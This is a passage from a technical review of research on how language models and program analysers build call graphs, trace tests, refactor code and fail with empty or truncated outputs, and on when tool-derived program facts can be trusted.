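PyCG beat every model that gave substantial answers. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, seems to do better in the first column only because it listed hardly any calls. TAJS did well there for a similar reason. It doesn't support modern JavaScript features such as classes, and it failed on 102 of the 126 programs and returned nothing. Jelly missed fewer calls than the models did but listed spurious ones in about as many programs.

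The set-up favoured both PyCG and the models. Most of the Python programs came from PyCG's own test suite, and the models received one question for each function in the reference answer, so they didn't have to work out which functions to report on.

Mistral Large handled all 12 dictionary programs perfectly, while PyCG missed a call to a function stored in a dictionary with Python's `update` method. Mistral Large had more trouble with functions that return other functions, where a line such as `func4()()` calls the function that `func4()` returns.

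The gap widened when the researchers also asked for the line on which each call happens. A variable may refer to one function on line 5 and a different one on line 9, so the model has to keep track of the order of events. HeaderGen, an analyser by some of the same researchers, found every call in 112 of 122 Python programs, and Mistral Large did so in 32.

The same models did better than the analysers at a related task, identifying the type of each variable, such as text or whole number. GPT-4o got 806 of 860 right, compared with 563 for HeaderGen. This is probably because types follow common habits. A variable called `name` usually holds text, and a model trained on a lot of code can predict this without tracing the program. Knowing what is typical helps much less in working out which of two functions with the same name a call runs.

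*Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (Su and McMillan, 2025) tested models of about the same age, GPT-4o mini, a version of Gemini, and CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, on methods from real Java and C projects. The models' call graphs overlapped very little with reference graphs from Doxygen, a program that generates documentation from source code. In Java, the number of links found in both graphs, divided by the number found in either, was 0.12 for GPT-4o mini and 0.19 for Gemini. GPT-4o mini missed 10,246 direct calls and included 11,735 extra ones. Adding a worked example to the prompt, or an instruction to think step by step, made little difference.

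These figures probably overstate the errors. In one example printed by Su and McMillan, a Java method called `setAlignment` calls `prepareCell`, `setHorizontalAlignment` and `setVerticalAlignment`. GPT-4o mini listed all three, along with three calls that `prepareCell` makes. Doxygen's graph leaves out `setVerticalAlignment` and everything that `prepareCell` calls, so the study counts several calls as extra even though they appear in the printed code. The model's one real mistake against Doxygen's graph was missing that `setHorizontalAlignment` also calls `prepareCell`. It is unknown how many of the 11,735 extra calls are like this.

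Other errors in the study are harder to attribute to the reference. In Java, Doxygen found three methods whose call graph contains a cycle, a chain of calls that leads back to a function already on it. GPT-4o mini's graphs had cycles for 1,510 methods. Recursion is uncommon in ordinary Java code, so most of these cycles are probably invented. A CodeLlama model that Su and McMillan had trained to summarise code produced another kind of fabrication. For `setAlignment`, it wrote a chain in which `prepareCell` calls `setHorizontalAlignment`, which calls `setVerticalAlignment`. In the code, `setAlignment` calls all three, one after another. The model also ended the chain with `setAttr`, which does not appear in the printed code.

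Training on Doxygen's own output changed the scores greatly. In Java, 94 percent of the links CodeLlama then listed were correct by Doxygen's standard, probably in part because it had learned which calls Doxygen leaves out. Even so, only 22 percent of its graphs were entirely correct, as can happen when errors on individual links compound.

*Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests models on nine tasks, from parsing code to building call graphs, and its later version extends the study to 21 models, including GPT-5-mini. The best models scored above 90 percent at reproducing the grammatical structure of code. On tasks about relations within a program, such as calls and data flow, the best models scored three to five times as high as middling ones. On some of these tasks, F1 ranged from 0 to 1 across projects, so an average over projects is a poor guide to how a model will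 do on any particular one.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would very likely do better, judging by Claude Mythos 5's GraphWalks scores. The older studies show that both failures occur even in programs short enough to read in a minute, so a larger context window can't fix them.

### RepoReasoner: files that a test runs

Wang, Wang and colleagues' *RepoReasoner* (2026) moved from toy programs to 14 real Python projects, mostly scientific libraries. They ran the projects' own tests and recorded every function call. This gives a more reliable reference than Doxygen's because it contains only calls that took place, although a different test might have run other versions of the same method. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and none had tools.

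In one task, the model received a test and a set of project files and had to list the files that the test runs. The prompts held up to 20,000 tokens, and the relevant share of the material ranged from a quarter to all of it, depending on the version.

| Model | Precision / recall, a quarter relevant | Precision / recall, all relevant | Whole list right, all relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.95 / 0.36 | 17% |
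| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.91 / 0.36 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.91 / 0.39 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 21% |

The files these models listed were mostly correct, but their lists were mostly incomplete. Irrelevant files lowered precision noticeably but hardly changed recall, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues read 100 failed answers and concluded that models identify the files a test imports directly but fail to follow the links from those files to others.

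The recall figures may somewhat understate the models' performance, because a model would lose marks for files it never saw. The noisy prompts contained only some of the files that the test ran, and a long chain may not have fitted into 20,000 tokens even in the clean version. Missing files can't be the whole explanation, though. When every file in the prompt was relevant, a model could have listed every file name without a false entry, so recall should have been much higher than 0.36 unless the prompts left out most of the files.

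In the second task, Wang and colleagues hid the expected result in a test and asked the model to fill it in, which requires following the calculation through several files. Even when the prompt contained exactly the files that the test ran, DeepSeek-R1 filled in only 69.1 percent of the values correctly, the best score. With files chosen by keyword matching, it got 58.5 percent.

Some of those failures were only errors of form, because the scoring required an exact match. A model that answered abc where the test expected the same word in quotation marks got no credit. Such errors made up about a third of the failures for Qwen2.5-14B, a small general model, and 5 percent for its version specialised in code. Wrong values made up between half and 83 percent of each model's failures. In one case, the right answer was the variable `expected`, but the model substituted `expected_tuples`, a similar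 name that the test defines only after the line in question.

DeepSeek-R1's failures cluster strongly on certain questions. Each model answered every question five times, and DeepSeek-R1 got at least one answer right on 80.3 percent of the questions. If it had a 69.1 percent chance of being right on every attempt at every question, that figure would have been 99.7 percent. Instead it failed all five times on about a fifth of the questions, so asking again does little to help with these.

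Wang and colleagues also changed the test inputs to check whether the models were remembering published code. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 66.6 to 58.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 from 69.1 to 65.0 percent, drops the researchers attribute to memorisation. But the tool that rewrote the tests was told to make them more complex and to consider unusual cases, so the new questions may have been harder.

### Errors in refactored code

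Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function or splitting a long one in two. All code that depends on the changed part has to keep working, so refactoring is a good test of whether a model accounts for cross-references.

Models do well when nothing else depends on the code. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 types of refactoring on short textbook examples. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time on 48 of the types, and GPT-4o mini on 14. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Pomian and colleagues of 1,752 cases in which a model proposed moving part of a function into a new one. Up to 76.3 percent of those suggestions were wrong. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the gap to the surrounding code alone.

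Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, took code from ten open-source Java projects, had models refactor it from a single prompt, and ran the projects' tests. In the median project, the share of refactorings that compiled and passed the tests was 66 percent for the open code model StarCoder2, 73 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 77 percent for Claude Sonnet and 81 percent for GPT-4o. Adding examples of good refactorings to the prompt didn't help, so unfamiliarity with the task probably doesn't explain the failures.

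The researchers then examined 300 of StarCoder2's failures by hand and gave each one a single cause:

| Cause | Share of the 300 failures |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or hallucination | 24.3% |
| Wrong or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% |
| Added functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% |
| Errors of syntax or structure | 9.7% |
| Unhandled special cases | 9.0% |
| Wrong types | 8.7% |
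| Variables out of scope or in conflict | 8.0% |

These are shares of failed refactorings, not of all refactorings. StarCoder2 failed in 31.6 percent of its attempts. If the 300 failures examined are typical, about 8 percent of its refactorings failed through misunderstood context or hallucination and about 5 percent through renaming. Both estimates are rough because the researchers took up to 35 failures from each project, however many it had.

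The categories also don't exactly match missed elements and substitutions. Inconsistent renaming is the closest to a miss, since the model changes a name in one place and leaves the old name in another. StarCoder2 received only the code it was to refactor, so it often had no information about where else a name occurred. The largest category is a mixture that includes unneeded methods and class members, which the model added without replacing anything.

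Cordeiro and colleagues got most of the failing refactorings to pass their tests. A simple program with no language model restored deleted imports, closed open brackets and corrected obvious type errors, which raised the share of passing refactorings from 68.4 to 80.3 percent. For the rest, StarCoder2 tried again up to ten times with the error messages, a list of its changes and GPT-4o's explanation of the failure, and the share reached 94.2 percent. Adding related code from elsewhere in the project gave no further gain. The 94.2 percent figure somewhat overstates the success of the repairs, because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to check them, and a refactoring that passes may still break something the tests don't cover.

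Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, tested whether refactoring a file breaks the code that depends on it. They chose 150 Java files that needed improvement and that other code depended on. Five model configurations each refactored every file twice, once from a single prompt and once as a team of agents, with information about the file's dependencies both times. Of the 1,455 complete results, 106 (7.3 percent) broke at least one detected caller elsewhere in the project. Each of those callers is an element the refactoring missed. Using several agents made no significant difference on the main measures of risk.

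The study classed 93.8 percent of the refactorings as having a high contract or dependency risk, meaning that they altered something other code might rely on, such as a method's arguments or an import. This rating is a reason to check a change, but it does not show that the change fails. Targeted tests gave conclusive results for only 65 of the refactorings. Of these, 60 passed, including 50 that the study had classed as high risk.

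## Empty, cut-off and unusable outputs

Some runs produce an empty reply, a reply that breaks off halfway or a patch that no program can apply. A programmer can check and correct a list with missing call sites, but these outputs leave nothing to check. Benchmarks often count all three as wrong answers, although their causes and remedies differ.

Most interfaces return a stop reason with each reply, a field that records why the model stopped writing, along with counts of input and output tokens. An ordinary wrong answer has a normal stop reason and a complete, readable reply. Other failures leave different traces:

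| Cause | What the log contains | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input longer than the window | an error, no output tokens | splitting the input or selecting less of it |
| Reasoning uses up the output allowance | a stop at the length limit, no answer text | a cap on reasoning, a larger allowance, sometimes a retry |
| Answer longer than the output limit | a stop at the length limit, text that breaks off | a larger allowance, or edits instead of whole files |
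| Model abbreviates the code | a normal stop, fewer lines than the original | edits instead of whole files |
| Reply cannot be parsed or applied | a normal stop, then an error from the parser or patch program | another edit format, automatic repair, a retry with the error message |
| Failed request | a timeout, rate-limit or server error | a retry |

### Input longer than the window

If the input is too long, the interface returns an error and the model never runs. Resending the same request doesn't help. Counting tokens beforehand predicts the error if the count uses the model's own tokenizer. Splitting the code into parts removes the error, but each call then lacks the code in the other parts.

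Some experiments shorten the input instead. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test on long texts, cut the input of three models to 120,000 tokens to leave 32,000 for the output. This avoids the error, but a model that never received the relevant passage may give a wrong answer that looks ordinary, and only the input token count shows that the shortened input was the cause.

An agent that starts with a short prompt can still overflow its context window later, because every tool result stays in the context. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, measured how often this happened with four models on SWE-bench Verified. An average of 78.7 percent of runs overflowed with a 32,000-token window, and 8.7 percent with a 128,000-token window. Deleting old tool results or summarising earlier steps prevented overflow at every window size.

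Overflow can also reverse the ranking of two models. At 32,000 tokens without measures against overflow, the 550-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3 fixed 6.4 percent of the issues and the 30-billion-parameter version fixed 9.4 percent. With those measures, the large model fixed 51 to 58 percent and the small one 21 to 24 percent.

Agents that submit no patch haven't necessarily overflowed their context. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to classify failed runs on a benchmark of large, multi-file changes, with each run limited to 50 turns and $2. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted nothing in 298 of its 533 failed runs, and GPT-5 attributed 171 of those to overflow. GPT-5 itself submitted nothing in 394 of its 541 failed runs, and it attributed 380 of those to misuse of tools. These classifications aren't fully reliable, since GPT-5 judged each run from its last 20 turns,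 but the difference between the two models is large.

### Reasoning that uses up the output allowance

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both usually count against the same output limit. If the reasoning reaches the limit first, the reply contains no answer. This can happen even with short inputs. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain run by language models, a DeepSeek model returned no visible text seven times after using exactly 12,000 output tokens. Its inputs were about 1,000 tokens long.

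Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven small open models on six sets of coding tasks with a 32,000-token limit. On several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the runs ended before any answer began. Of all the runs that ended this way, 94 percent contained a loop, a passage repeated at least three times over 2,000 characters or more. Loops almost never appeared in runs that produced an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

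A higher token limit helps a model that needs more tokens to finish, but does little for one stuck in a loop. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 100 hard programming-contest problems five times each. The model reached a 128,000-token limit in 150 of the 500 runs, and 35 runs contained no code. With a 250,000-token limit, 21 runs still contained no code, and the score rose only from 66.8 to 70.0 percent. In one run the model repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.

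A programmer who controls how the model generates text can end its reasoning after a set number of tokens and make it start its answer. In Twist and colleagues' tests, the best cap raised the average score of CodeReason-7B, an Nvidia model, by almost 20 percentage points. Asking for brevity in the prompt was less dependable. One such instruction cut the share of Qwen3-8B runs that gave no answer from 21.4 to 3.6 percent, but lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B by 17 to 19 points.

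A retry may also work if it changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 returned empty replies to 27 of 1,500 calls at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1.0, 25 of those 27 calls produced an answer. Twist and colleagues also used temperature zero, so loops may be rarer in ordinary use than in their results.

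The problem is much smaller in the strongest models. In Gao and colleagues' tests, two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the 128,000-token limit in 500 runs each, and Claude Fable 5 reached it three times. Fable 5 returned no code in nine runs, but six of those were safety refusals, which have their own stop reason.

### Answers longer than the limit

Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each have an output limit of 128,000 tokens, according to Gao and colleagues. At 10 to 20 tokens a line, that is 6,400 to 12,800 lines of code, minus any tokens used for reasoning. Few source files are that long, so a reply more often breaks off because the application set a lower limit. *LatentMD* (2026) allowed 7,168 tokens per reply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hit that limit in 12.3 percent of its replies. The rate was 26.1 percent for Go, where the model's answers were long, and 2.2 percent for shell scripts.

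The model normally has no information about the output token limit, so it doesn't shorten its answer to fit. If the text breaks off in the middle of a line, the fault is obvious. But a Python file that ends between two functions still parses, and a test that doesn't use the missing functions will pass. The stop reason is then the clearest sign that something is missing.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends choosing the limit on reply length by experiment, using a sample of tasks kept apart from the test. The researcher raises the limit until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops rising.

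### Code that the model abbreviates

A model asked to return a long file with one change may replace several hundred lines with a comment such as "rest of the file unchanged", or drop functions without leaving any comment. The reply ends normally, so checking the stop reason won't catch the missing code, and a program has to compare the reply with the original. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) did this by dividing the size of the returned file by the size of the original, after removing comments and white space from both. The task was only to add comments, so the ratio should have been 1, but it fell as files got longer.

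Unfinished code elsewhere in the prompt can cause placeholders. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) gave code models the beginnings of real Python files and had them write the next function. The median model left that function unfinished in 34.5 percent of cases when an earlier function in the prompt was a skeleton, with a heading but no working body, and in 1.1 percent when there was no skeleton. These unfinished answers were often correct, because the real function was unfinished too. But when the real function had a body, a skeleton above it still raised the share of unfinished answers from 0.5 to 7.1 percent. Completing or removing skeletons before calling the model may prevent some placeholders.

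Models also have trouble copying long stretches of data. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) asked models to reproduce lists of numbers in code. On average, they reproduced 63 percent of the numbers in lists of 100, 16 percent in lists of 300 and 7 percent in lists of 500. No run copied a list of 300 or 500 in full.

It is less clear whether the strongest 2026 models still abbreviate long source files. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing, and that the damage was worse in longer documents. But that figure includes wrong changes as well as omissions, and the documents came from 52 fields, only one of which was programming. In two posts on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes)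 refuses to produce complete code* and *Suggestion for model improvement*, users complain that Gemini models write placeholders even when told to produce finished code. The posts show that some 2026 models still do this, but not how common it is.

In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 usually rewrote whole configuration files well, although its results varied between repeated runs on 6 of the 83 tasks. Configuration files are usually much shorter than large source files, so this is weak evidence about rewriting long files.

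### Patches that cannot be applied

Asking for edits instead of whole files avoids most abbreviation, but the edits have to fit the original exactly. The usual patch format, the unified diff, groups changed lines into hunks, each with a few unchanged lines around the change and a header that gives line numbers and counts. Strict programs such as `git apply` reject a hunk if its counts or unchanged lines don't match.

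Small formatting errors can cause a patch to be rejected. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a correct change from `return 1` to `return 2` could fail because the patch header gave the line count as four instead of three. The paper's agent recounts the lines and corrects the header. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that a patch by Kimi K2.7-Code failed because of an extra blank line.

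A more tolerant program can apply many patches that would otherwise fail, but it can put some in the wrong place. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* applied the same 415 model-written diffs in several ways. Strict application produced a correct file for 2.7 percent of them. A program that ignored the line numbers and searched for matching text did so for 67.5 percent, without misplacing any. The standard `patch` program applied 96.4 percent, but 14.0 percent of the diffs it applied went to the wrong place or damaged neighbouring lines, with no error message. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found no such silent errors with unified diffs and the same program. The difference may come from the first paper's configuration files, which often contain several nearly identical blocks.

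A rejected patch may contain a correct solution, depending on the model. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) let agents edit named parts of a program, such as a function, instead of raw text. The number of runs that ended with an empty patch fell from 233 to 36 for GPT-5-nano, and its accuracy rose by 20.8 points. For Qwen3-8B the number fell from 179 to 138, but accuracy did not improve, so the edit format probably wasn't what limited that model's accuracy.

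Rates of unusable output vary widely between benchmarks. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), whose tasks come from a large compiler project, 64 percent of the incorrect patches could not be applied. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tested 11 leading model configurations, errors by the agent or in its patch prevented a verdict in 21 of 1,749 attempts (1.2 percent).

### Failed requests

A request can fail because of a rate limit, a dropped connection or a crashed server. If the test program then stores an empty string as the reply, the model appears to have failed. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek and 8 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna failed. The simulation recorded each failure as an order for zero goods and as a broken rule. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute, and they stopped once the program stayed within it.

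Failures of this kind can account for more trials than the differences between models. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) set aside about 27 percent of the trials in its Terminal-Bench data as infrastructure failures. These failures often come in clusters. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), there were short periods when every new run failed. Several empty replies with close time stamps are therefore a reason to check the error log before blaming the model.

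Timeouts need separate treatment because an agent may have finished the work before its time ran out. In the Terminal-Bench data, 11.8 percent of timed-out runs passed when graders tested the files the agent had left.

### What missing answers do to a score

Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions are about codebases that exceed a model's context window. The model answers 42 of the other 60 correctly, or 70 percent. If the 40 rejected inputs count as wrong, the reported score is 42 percent.

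Both figures are accurate. The 42 percent is the share of all the questions that this model, used this way, can answer, and it is the right figure for someone whose codebases resemble the benchmark's. The 70 percent is the model's accuracy on the questions whose input fit in its window. It doesn't predict how the model would do on the other 40 with a larger window, since questions about larger codebases may be harder.

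Now suppose a search tool lets the same model answer half of those 40 questions correctly and makes no difference to the rest. The score rises from 42 to 62 percent, although the model is no more accurate on the 60 questions it could already answer. Reporting the two groups separately shows this.

Gao and colleagues reported solve rates both for all runs and for only the runs that contained code. The rates were 66.8 and 71.8 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, and 90.4 and 92.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.

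Researchers use different rules for which outputs to exclude from scoring. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) counts refusals, badly formatted replies and cut-off replies as failures, but excludes interface errors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes runs that hit a length limit. Under the SWE-bench rules, an empty patch counts as an unsolved issue, regardless of why it is empty.

Published scores often lack the details needed to compare them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked the sources of about 60 such scores and found that 69 percent did not report a token limit and 93 percent did not report a turn limit.

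## What makes a program fact verified

A verified program fact is a statement that a fixed procedure has computed from a program's code, so it depends on both the procedure and the version of the code. An example is "in the current files, pyright matches the call in `checkout.py` to the `total` function in `billing.py`".

A program fact is verified if anyone can repeat the computation that produced it and get the same answer. It can still be false, because the computation may ignore some feature of the language or the files may have changed since it ran.

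### What each kind of tool establishes

The shop program from the earlier examples gives one fact of each kind:

| Source of the fact | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | the string `total(` occurs on four lines | which function each line uses |
| Parser | `billing.py` defines a function `total` with one parameter | which calls run that function |
| Language server or type checker | the call in `checkout.py` refers to the `total` in `billing.py` | whether that line ever runs |
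| Static analyser | `monthly` may call `amount` in `Invoice` or in `FixedInvoice` | which version runs for a given invoice |
| Test or execution trace | `monthly` called `amount` in `FixedInvoice` during one test | what happens with other inputs |

Features with the same name can rely on different kinds of fact. Sourcegraph's *Search-based code navigation* describes a "find references" feature that searches for the name as a whole word, then filters the matches by file type and, for some languages, by import. GitHub uses a parser to find definitions and references with a given name. The parser can ignore the comment about the card in `checkout.py`, but a search by name still matches both `total` functions.

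Stronger statements about a program aren't necessarily more reliable. Text search is almost never wrong when it reports that a string occurs on a line. A language server can identify which function a call refers to, but it has to model the language's rules, and mistakes in the code can mislead it. For example, Python doesn't enforce type annotations when a program runs, so a wrong annotation can lead a language server to the wrong function.

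### Four conditions for a reliable answer

The argument that tools make a model's answers reliable depends on four conditions:

1. The fact is correct, and complete enough for the task.
2. The fact bears on the task.
3. The model asks for it.
4. The model uses it faithfully in its answer.

If each of the four conditions held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66 percent of the time. Better analysis mainly improves the first condition. It doesn't help if the model never runs the query, and models sometimes accept false tool results as readily as true ones. But the other conditions hardly matter if the facts are wrong or badly incomplete.

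### Soundness and completeness

A call graph is sound if it contains every call that can happen in some run of the program. It is complete, in the technical sense, if it contains only such calls, and many researchers say "precise" instead. Below, "complete" has its ordinary meaning of leaving nothing out, which is what soundness means for a call graph. A sound graph has a recall of 1, and a perfectly precise one has a precision of 1.

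One more file for the shop shows why it is hard to have both.

```python
# admin.py
import billing

def run(name, items):
    return getattr(billing, name)(items)
```

Python's `getattr` fetches the function whose name is stored in `name`. If an administrator types `total` into a form, `run` calls the `total` in `billing.py`, although the word "total" doesn't appear in the file that contains `run`. A sound call graph has to link `run` to every function in `billing.py`, even if the form only offers one of them. Building a precise graph would require knowing what people will type. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can produce a graph that is both sound and precise for every program.

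Analysers could still be sound by accepting many false links, but most aren't. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 analysers on Android apps and compared their call graphs with the methods that executed. One of the tools, FlowDroid, can build its graph in several ways. The simplest links a call to every version of a method that inheritance allows, and it missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app. A more precise one, SPARK, also tracks which objects can reach each call. In theory the extra precision should remove only impossible calls, but SPARK missed an average of 1,965 executed methods.

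### Why "no references found" is weak evidence

A programmer can check a listed reference by opening the file and reading the line. An empty result has no line to check, and it is correct only if the tool covered every relevant file and every way the code can call the function.

Empty results can often be wrong even when the tool rarely fails. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 100 are unused, and a tool misses every reference to 5 percent of the 900 in use. It reports 145 as unused, but 45 of them, or 31 percent, are in use. Deleting all 145 would break the program.

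In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs to check whether functions that a call graph shows as unreachable do in fact run. The programs were asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains of a website. The researchers used Joern, an open-source analyser, to build the call graphs and list the functions that no chain of calls reaches from the start of the program. Of the 123 functions listed for asciinema, 113 ran, as did 19 of the 24 listed for Sublist3r. The researchers chose these programs because Joern disagreed with call graphs that people had built by hand, so the error rates are probably far above average.

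A few missing links caused a large share of the errors. When a user types a command such as `play`, asciinema looks up the class for that command and runs it through a variable. Joern missed that step, so it also missed everything below it. Adding four links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Reaching all 113 took 50 links, most of which added a single function.

The graphs built by hand were not a safe reference either. They left 66 of the 123 functions unreachable, but 57 of those ran. A security scanner had reported five possible weaknesses in functions that Joern marked unreachable, and all five functions ran. A filter that hid findings in unreachable code would have hidden all five weaknesses.

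A tool can answer "unknown" when there are signs that its graph is unreliable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that does this, for example when a function's name starts with an underscore or its file has few links. The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r to "unknown", but none of the five that concerned security findings. There were too few correct verdicts to show whether the rule leaves them unchanged.

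### What the tools cannot follow

**Dynamic languages.** In Python, a variable can hold a function or class, and some syntax runs functions without naming them. A `with` block runs set-up and clean-up functions, and reading a property runs code even though it looks like reading a stored value. These two kinds of call accounted for 29 of the 73 that Joern missed in asciinema. Joern also missed 9 of the 11 calls that create an object of a class with a lower-case name, but none of the 7 for classes with a capitalized name. It seems to rely on Python's convention of capitalizing class names, which users are unlikely to guess.

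PyCG missed no calls in 110 of 126 tiny Python programs. In 39 real projects, it found only 49 percent of the observed calls, according to a 2024 study by Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite. Most of the missing calls were to methods of Python's built-in types, which matter little to someone changing the project's own functions. For Java, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a 2020 study by Sui and colleagues that found a median recall of 0.884 across 31 programs.

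A program uses **reflection** when it looks up classes or functions by name while it runs, as `admin.py` does. Analysers often support only part of it. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a Java example in which the program stores the fixed class name "Target" in a variable before looking it up. OPAL, a Java analyser, handles the lookup only when the name is written directly in the call. With the variable, it omits the later call to `hello` in `Target` and gives no warning.

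Program analysers can miss calls that pass through compiler-generated code or a framework. The Java compiler turns a lambda, a short unnamed function, into a hidden method that the program connects at run time. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives an example of a lambda that calls a method `doSomething`. With default settings, the analyser WALA finds the call, but another, Soot, omits it and treats `doSomething` as unreachable. In a framework example from Samhi and colleagues, an Android app calls `execute` on a task, and Android then runs the app's `doInBackground` method, which no line of the app calls.

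Many projects compile different files for different systems. According to Go's *Navigation features*, a references query about a symbol in `foo_windows.go` never returns anything from `bar_linux.go`, because the language server analyses one configuration at a time. The same page warns that the server's call hierarchy leaves out dynamic calls and may not be exhaustive. An agent that receives only the query results doesn't see that warning.

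**Stale indexes.** Large projects are slow to analyse, so many tools store the results in an index, which goes out of date as the code changes. Sourcegraph's *Precise code navigation* describes indexes that someone has to regenerate and upload periodically. A coding agent's own edits cause the same problem, because each one can falsify facts that the agent gathered earlier and still has in its context. *StateTape* (2026) addresses this with a graph of the project's functions, methods and classes. It applies each edit to the graph, identifies which functions, methods and classes changed, and marks the agent's earlier records about them as outdated.

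Stale facts are also easier to catch when they are positive. If an index lists a call that someone has deleted, the agent finds out when it opens the line. If someone has added a call since the last update, the result gives no sign of it. Jarmak recommends that a query against an outdated index return an explicit error, and that the agent use plain text search on the current files until the index is rebuilt. Any cache of earlier answers needs the same check, or it will keep returning old results after the index is up to date.

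### How much the analysers miss

Android is probably close to a worst case for call graphs, because the system decides when most of an app's code runs. In *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, Islam and Guan (2026) tested five analysers on DroidBench, a set of small apps that each contain something hard to analyse. They recorded calls while the apps ran and counted how many appeared in each analyser's graph. They also tested the analysers on 1,055 real apps, where they looked for Android methods that handle sensitive data.

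| Analyser | Recorded calls found, average of 119 DroidBench apps | Recorded calls found, aliasing app only | Sensitive methods found, median of 261 real apps | Real apps with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androguard | 100% | 100% | 78.3% | 100% |
| Gator | 98.2% | 90.9% | 95.6% | 69.5% |
| NatiDroid | 98.2% | 90.9% | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| FlowDroid | 73.6% | 15.2% | 36.8% | 94.5% |
| MaMaDroid | 73.3% | 15.2% | 36.6% | 94.8% |

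The most extreme figures, 15.2 percent for two of the tools, come from a single app that tests aliasing, where two variables refer to the same object. The averages are a better guide, and they show that FlowDroid and MaMaDroid still miss about a quarter of the recorded calls.

Androguard's perfect score is partly due to its easier task, which is to list the calls written in an app's compiled code, whether or not anything can reach them. The recordings could also name the method written in the call instead of the version that ran, which matches what Androguard lists. Gator's graphs are also large, with a median of 1.67 million links, compared with 13,570 for FlowDroid. Islam and Guan couldn't tell how many of the extra links are impossible, because a call that didn't happen during a test might still happen later. Gator also ran out of memory on 258 apps, and an agent that gets no graph for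 an app should not report that it found no calls.

Samhi and colleagues found larger gaps. On the apps that all 13 of their analysers could process, the tools missed an average of 61 percent of the executed methods. Gator was among the worst in that study but covered the most sensitive methods in Islam and Guan's. The two studies counted different methods and set the tools up differently, so neither result shows how Gator performs in general. Much of the loss came from methods that Android or another framework calls directly, which made up about a sixth of the methods in the recordings. An analyser that misses one of these may also miss hundreds of other methods reached through it.

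Execution traces are also incomplete. Samhi and colleagues ran each app for five minutes with random input and reached, on average, only 8 percent of its methods. Every call recorded in a trace can certainly happen, but others that are missing may happen with different input.

These results come from security tools, and five of the tools' developers told Samhi and colleagues that a sound graph was never their goal. A language server's list of references is probably much closer to complete for an ordinary function that other code calls by name, in a typed language with an up-to-date index, though it can still be incomplete. The evidence is enough to trust most listed facts, but an empty result doesn't prove that no references exist in code that relies on frameworks, reflection or functions stored in variables.

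### Tracing missed calls to their causes

An incomplete call graph would do less harm if the tool reported which code it could not fully analyze. CGRizz, a system by Rafieian and colleagues, adds such reports to WALA, OPAL and Soot. It starts with calls that happened when a program ran but were missing from the tool's graph. For each missing call, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the program and the tool's source code and proposes a cause. CGRizz accepts the proposal only if three checks succeed: code added to the program detects the suspected pattern when the program runs, a small test program reproduces the missing call, and a warning added to the tool appears when the tool processes that test.

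Of 1,459 missed calls, 151 passed these checks directly, and the researchers confirmed the cause of each by hand. CGRizz matched another 1,227 to causes it had already found. When the researchers had it analyse 100 of those separately, 86 had the matched cause.

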